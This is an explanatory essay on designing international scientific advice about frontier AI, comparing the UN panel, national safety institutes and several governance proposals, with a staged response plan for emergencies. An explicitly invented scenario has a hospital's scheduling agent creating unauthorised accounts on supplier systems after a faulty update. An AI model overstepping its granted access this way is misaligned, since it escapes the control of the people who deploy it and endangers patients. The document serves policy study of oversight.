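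The UN panel named the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. It did not say how confident it was in its other findings, so readers cannot tell which are nearly certain and which are the best available guesses.

AISI and METR were clearer, perhaps because they were describing their own measurements and not summarising hundreds of studies. AISI said its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Leaving out any one model moved its 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows only that the older models fitted a steady trend. It does not make the future rate nearly certain, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then departed from that trend.

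The reports seldom state what result would lead their authors to revise a particular claim. The February 2026 passage on automated attacks came closest, because Bengio and colleagues explained their view by saying that AI could not carry out long sequences of steps. When a model finished AISI's 32-step attack in May, a reader who remembered that explanation would have known that the passage needed another look, without waiting for the next edition.

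## Designing standing advice on frontier AI across countries

British ministers can ask AISI whether new tests have made a published report out of date. Most governments have no such institute, so they rely on what developers, international panels and other countries share with them about frontier AI.

### What carries over from older bodies

An AI panel can adopt many practices from bodies that advise on epidemics or climate. It can date its statements, separate likelihood from confidence, publish members' interests and label corrections, since these practices work the same way in any subject. It's harder to copy how the older bodies got their evidence, how openly they published it and when they stopped work.

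*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that 234 scientists had drawn on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, whereas there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. More exists now, but much of the best evidence is never published in a journal. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that official scientific reports have usually relied on peer-reviewed papers and government data. But AI researchers often publish outside peer review, and companies own much of the most recent data.

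Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect companies' test results, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the rest to scientists. Reporting duties and legal protection could encourage companies to give accurate answers. The scientists would have to trust the intermediaries' choices about what to remove, so the intermediaries should at least keep the originals for later inspection.

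Some findings will have to stay secret for a time, such as an unfixed flaw that lets attackers break into hospital software. The US biosecurity board's plan to share bird flu details privately failed because no system existed for doing so. An AI panel should therefore agree in advance who may read a confidential annex and when it becomes public.

The panel also can't count on finding experts without industry ties, because companies fund so much AI research. And it has no obvious end date. SAGE could stand down when an epidemic eased, but AI developers release new models every few months. It makes sense to have a standing panel that monitors new developments, and small emergency groups that close when an incident is over and hand their papers to the panel.

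### Three proposals and what governments adopted

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would build expert agreement on the technology's opportunities and risks. They thought governments might need to act before some harms appeared, which would be difficult while experts disagreed about how AI would develop. The commission could also organise conferences and publish research agendas to attract scientists to neglected subjects.

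Ho and colleagues had doubts about the commission they proposed. Having members from many countries would give it more legitimacy, but might also make agreement harder, and governments might politicise its work. The researchers concluded that the speed of AI progress might call for nimbler, less formal panels.

Events have mostly supported that doubt. The UK had an interim version of the International AI Safety Report six months after commissioning it. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN panel, but took another 17 months to appoint its members.

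After a workshop held by Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pouget and colleagues argued in a paper that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to every government. They therefore recommended that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year.

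They compared three possible hosts for the yearly report. The network of national AI safety institutes had the closest links to developers but represented only a small group of countries on friendly terms with each other. The OECD had long experience of producing annual reports, but its 38 members were mostly rich countries and usually decided by consensus. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, had fewer political associations but often depended on funding for individual projects.

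Governments adopted about half of this plan. Two reports now exist, but the independent one still has no permanent host institution. The UN also combined features that Pouget and colleagues had wanted to keep separate. Its panel's first report covered seven fields, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but the panel reports every year and governments don't approve the text.

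Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still fail to win political support. The first hasn't happened so far, since critics have complained that the panel gives frontier risks too much prominence. The second has partly happened, because the United States voted against the panel. But the US government objected to the UN working on AI governance at all, so giving governments more control over the text would probably not have changed its vote.

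Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published the most detailed plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while governments were still negotiating.

| | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | What the UN adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report | The General Assembly appoints the experts, and no government approves the report |
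| Number of experts | 15–20 on a main committee, plus 15–20 in each of four working groups | 40, who can form working groups |
| Industry employees | None on the main committee, up to three in each working group | Allowed, with a duty to disclose interests |
| Governments' changes to the text | Two-thirds of the council can amend it, and any council member can add a dissenting footnote | None |
| Urgent subjects | Working groups issue extra reports, first as preliminary drafts | The panel issues thematic briefs |

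The two-thirds rule was meant to stop a single government from holding up a sentence, as one can at the IPCC. Changing the experts' wording would take the votes of 27 of the 40 states. Approving the whole report would take the same number, so 14 states could block a report they could not amend. The UN's simpler design avoids this risk.

Morse and colleagues wanted roughly 75 to 100 experts, a more realistic number for the work than the 40 on the UN panel, which covers much the same ground. The panel also has to produce thematic briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A pool of outside specialists who could check a brief within days would help.

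Robert Trager of Oxford is an author of all three proposals, and Bengio is an author of the first. The proposals' agreement that an international panel is needed is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate groups.

### Proposals for an emergency group

None of the three proposals explains in detail who would advise governments on the first day of an AI emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts from several countries. The teams would diagnose the threat, advise governments and help limit the damage. National AI institutes would host them, starting with those in countries that already trust one another.

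Their best evidence for giving advice quickly is the WannaCry ransomware attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Some NHS trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. If advisers say nothing until they understand an attack, hospitals have to guess what to do, which can also cause harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but officials accepted its lead because of its technical expertise.

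Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, triggered by conditions that governments set beforehand. This would make the institutes both advisers and decision-makers. An institute that had ordered a company to shut down a model would have a reason to defend the order when new evidence arrived. It would be safer for a regulator or minister to give the order and for the institute to keep assessing whether it was still justified.

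Other proposals deal with gaps in individual countries. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that developers and AI institutes should meet the country's emergency coordinators before a crisis. TIME reported that a London think tank wanted British officials to have emergency powers to demand information from technology companies and restrict access to their models. Without the power to demand information, even a well-prepared SAGE could spend the first day of an AI emergency waiting for a company's lawyers to approve its release.

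China has made some progress towards a national system. Its emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A later official guide sorts generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that measures to prevent catastrophes during AI development remain underdeveloped.

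In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Even if she is right about Europe, the Act does little for a hospital in Kenya. A registry would help advisers in any country judge whether an incident was unusual.

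Governments have not yet set up a cross-border emergency advisory group of the kind Wilkinson and colleagues describe. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came closest, but it took ten weeks, which is too long for officials who need to know what to switch off.

### Dividing the work between shared and national advice

A test result can be useful in every country. Estonia doesn't need to repeat another country's test of whether an AI agent can break into a standard hospital network. But only Estonians are likely to know how many of their hospitals have that kind of network and how quickly they could go back to paper.

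Countries can agree on how likely a harm is and still be right to make different decisions. If the chance of harm is 8 per cent, a country that would lose 100 has an expected loss of 8, so a restriction that prevents the harm but costs 10 is not worth imposing. A country that depends more heavily on the software and would lose 200 has an expected loss of 16, which makes the same restriction worthwhile. A single international recommendation would be wrong for one of them.

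| Source of advice | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared assessment | Gives every government the same account of the evidence | Slow, and remote from local conditions |
| National advisers | Judge local exposure and the cost of each measure | Few countries have enough specialists |
| A network of national institutes | Tests models and repeats surprising results | Covers few countries, and governments can withdraw |
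| Reliance on other countries' findings | Costs little | Leaves out local languages, systems and priorities |

Most smaller states will have to rely on others for testing. They still need a few people who can read the results and explain them to ministers. Northern Ireland lacked such people in early 2020. Smaller states could also share a regional institute, as Pouget and colleagues suggest, and concentrate on what others are likely to miss. For example, a model's safeguards may work less well in a language its developers have hardly tested.

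The network of national institutes seems best suited to urgent technical work, because its members already test models together and some have agreements with developers. The UN panel is better placed to distribute the findings, because governments outside the network can question the panel's members and have some reason to regard the panel as theirs.

But governments want different things from a shared assessment. The UN (2026) record of the February vote shows that China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue". The UK wanted it to publish how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. The United States opposed the panel altogether. According to AP (2026), the US representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," and added that authoritarian regimes might influence them. She also called the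 selection of members "non-transparent".

The first American objection is to a regulatory power that the panel doesn't have. But non-binding advice can still influence rules, so a government that opposes international rules has some reason to worry about who writes the advice. The complaint about transparency is fairer, and publishing the procedures the UK asked for would partly answer it.

American opposition matters mainly because many frontier developers are based in the United States. Two American professors sit on the UN panel, but they serve as individuals and can't promise access to anyone's tests. The US government said it would work with "like-minded nations", which leaves room for joint testing through the institutes. The panel could use the results of that testing once they were public, even if the US government never recognised the panel.

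### An invented incident at 24 hours, 3 days, 14 days and 90 days

The following incident is invented, along with its company, figures and advisory group.

On 1 June 2027 a hospital in Lisbon notices that an AI agent it uses to schedule operations has created accounts for itself on a supplier's computers. Two Canadian hospitals report the same. All three use an agent from Larkfield, an American company with 2,000 customers. No patients have been harmed. Nobody knows whether the cause is an attacker who has taken control of the agents, the agents going beyond their instructions, or an ordinary software fault.

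Eight members of an international standing panel are on call for such cases, and staff from four national institutes support them. The panel has authorised these eight to publish statements under their own names without having the other members approve the wording.

| Statement | Main judgement | Confidence | Who receives it | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, 2 June | Three hospitals are affected, and others probably are. The cause is unknown | Low | Emergency contacts in every government; the public gets a short notice | The 3-day statement. It lapses on 4 June in any case |
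| 3 days, 4 June | Perhaps 30 to 90 customers are affected. An outside attacker is likely | Low | The same contacts, all Larkfield's customers and the public | The 14-day statement, or an earlier one if attacks spread |
| 14 days, 15 June | 24 customers are affected. A faulty update highly likely led agents to exceed their instructions | High on the number, moderate on the cause | Everyone, except for an annex on the method | The 90-day statement |
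| 90 days, 30 August | The update was almost certainly the cause, and the repair works in tests. Other companies' agents may have the same weakness | High on the cause, low on other agents | Everyone, including the annex if the weakness has been fixed | The panel's next annual report, or an earlier update if another agent does the same |

#### The first three days

The first job is to save the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an online proposal its writer calls early-stage, recommends preserving evidence in the first six hours, before a favoured explanation becomes the official one. The 24-hour statement therefore asks hospitals to copy the agents' activity logs. It also says they can cut the agents off from outside networks while keeping the scheduling software running. Disconnecting the agents causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so hospitals can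 do it before anyone knows the cause.

The group can't count on getting the facts in time through incident-reporting rules. California requires developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which this one may not. New York's limit for safety incidents is 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to public authorities, and no law requires the authorities to share them with an international group. Until the reports reach them, the advisers depend on the hospitals and on whatever Larkfield volunteers.

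By the third day Larkfield has checked 400 of its 2,000 customers and found 12 affected, or 3 per cent. If those 400 were a random sample, the total number affected would probably be between 30 and 90. But Larkfield checked its largest customers first, which may be more likely to have the problem. The group therefore has low confidence in the range, even though it looks fairly precise, and has to explain why in the statement.

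The accounts all appeared on the same night, which looks like a coordinated attack. Six of the eight advisers think an attacker is likely. The other two suspect a fault in Larkfield's software, and the statement gives their reasons but not their names.

#### The 14-day and 90-day statements

By day 14 Larkfield has checked every customer. The earlier count of 12 included one hospital twice, under two names, so the advisers correct it to 11. Another 13 of the remaining 1,600 customers were affected, which brings the total to 24. This full count replaces the estimate of 30 to 90, which was too high because large customers ran more agents and were more likely to be affected.

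Two institutes have also tested the agent separately. It created unauthorised accounts in 9 of 200 runs with the update that Larkfield installed on the night in question, and in none of 200 runs without it. The update explains why everything happened on one night, which had been the main evidence for an attacker. But the older version's clean result doesn't prove that it is safe. A rough statistical rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

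The group sends this statement to everyone who received the previous one, because a hospital still working from the 4 June text could waste weeks looking for an attacker who doesn't exist. The annex goes only to Larkfield and the institutes that need it to test a repair. If it went to more than 190 governments, it would probably leak, and some of them might use it. Governments without the annex still get full instructions for protecting their hospitals, but must take part of the explanation on trust.

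By day 90 the institutes have tested the repair, and outside specialists have reviewed the emergency group's account. The group stands down, and the standing panel takes over the remaining worry that agents from other companies might behave the same way.

Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident would help. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests that developers write a safety case about national security before releasing a model, and that any event that weakens a claim in it should count as an incident. If Larkfield had claimed that its agent could not create accounts without permission, the first report from Lisbon would have been enough to call the group together, even though nobody was hurt.

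### Capture, false authority, duplication and delay

Companies can influence an advisory group through money and jobs, and by deciding what evidence it sees first. Larkfield could skew the estimate of 4 June without an ally among the advisers because it chose which customers to check. The hospitals' logs and the institutes' tests gave the group evidence that the company didn't control. Rules on conflicts of interest are still necessary, especially after Ahmed reported on the UN panel's ties to donors, but they can't replace a second source of evidence.

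Governments can capture advisers too. Pouget and colleagues rated the independence of the national institutes as only "mixed", because politicians fund them and may want to attract AI companies. An institute would find it harder to withhold an unwelcome result if institutes in other countries had run the same test.

An international panel can also make a guess look like settled science, and even its definitions can mislead. In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is broader than the one in the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024, and arguably covers the Hugging Face break-in, which the older one did not. Although Bengio chaired both groups, a minister comparing the two texts might think the danger had grown more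 than it had. A standing body should keep a public list of its definitions and announce when it changes one.

Without a panel, ministers would still hear guesses, but from companies, campaigners and whichever experts they happened to know. A panel's dated statement that includes confidence levels and dissent is easier to challenge than their advice. The interim report included dissent in one case, printing the Irish representative's concern that its general tone was "excessively negative".

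Duplication is a more practical problem, because the same few specialists could end up writing several versions of one report. Pouget and colleagues suggest a written agreement under which the UN would formally request the independent report and use it in its own work. They would keep the publication dates separate so that a political dispute at the UN could not delay the independent report. This seems right for summaries of research, but duplicating tests is useful because a result is more credible when two institutes reach it independently.

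A panel of 40 can't agree on a text in a day, but a group of eight can say what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will issue an update. The panel has to authorise the group in advance, and someone has to pay for its members to be on call. Setting this up among 193 countries could take years, so a few willing institutes should probably start without waiting for the rest.

The teams that investigate AI incidents should send their warnings to every government from the start. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how poorer countries suffered from the 2008 financial crisis but had little say in the rules that followed. The same could happen if a few rich countries investigated every AI incident and told the others only what to do. Small states could at least send specialists to work in the teams, so that they had someone at home who understood how the next statement was reached.
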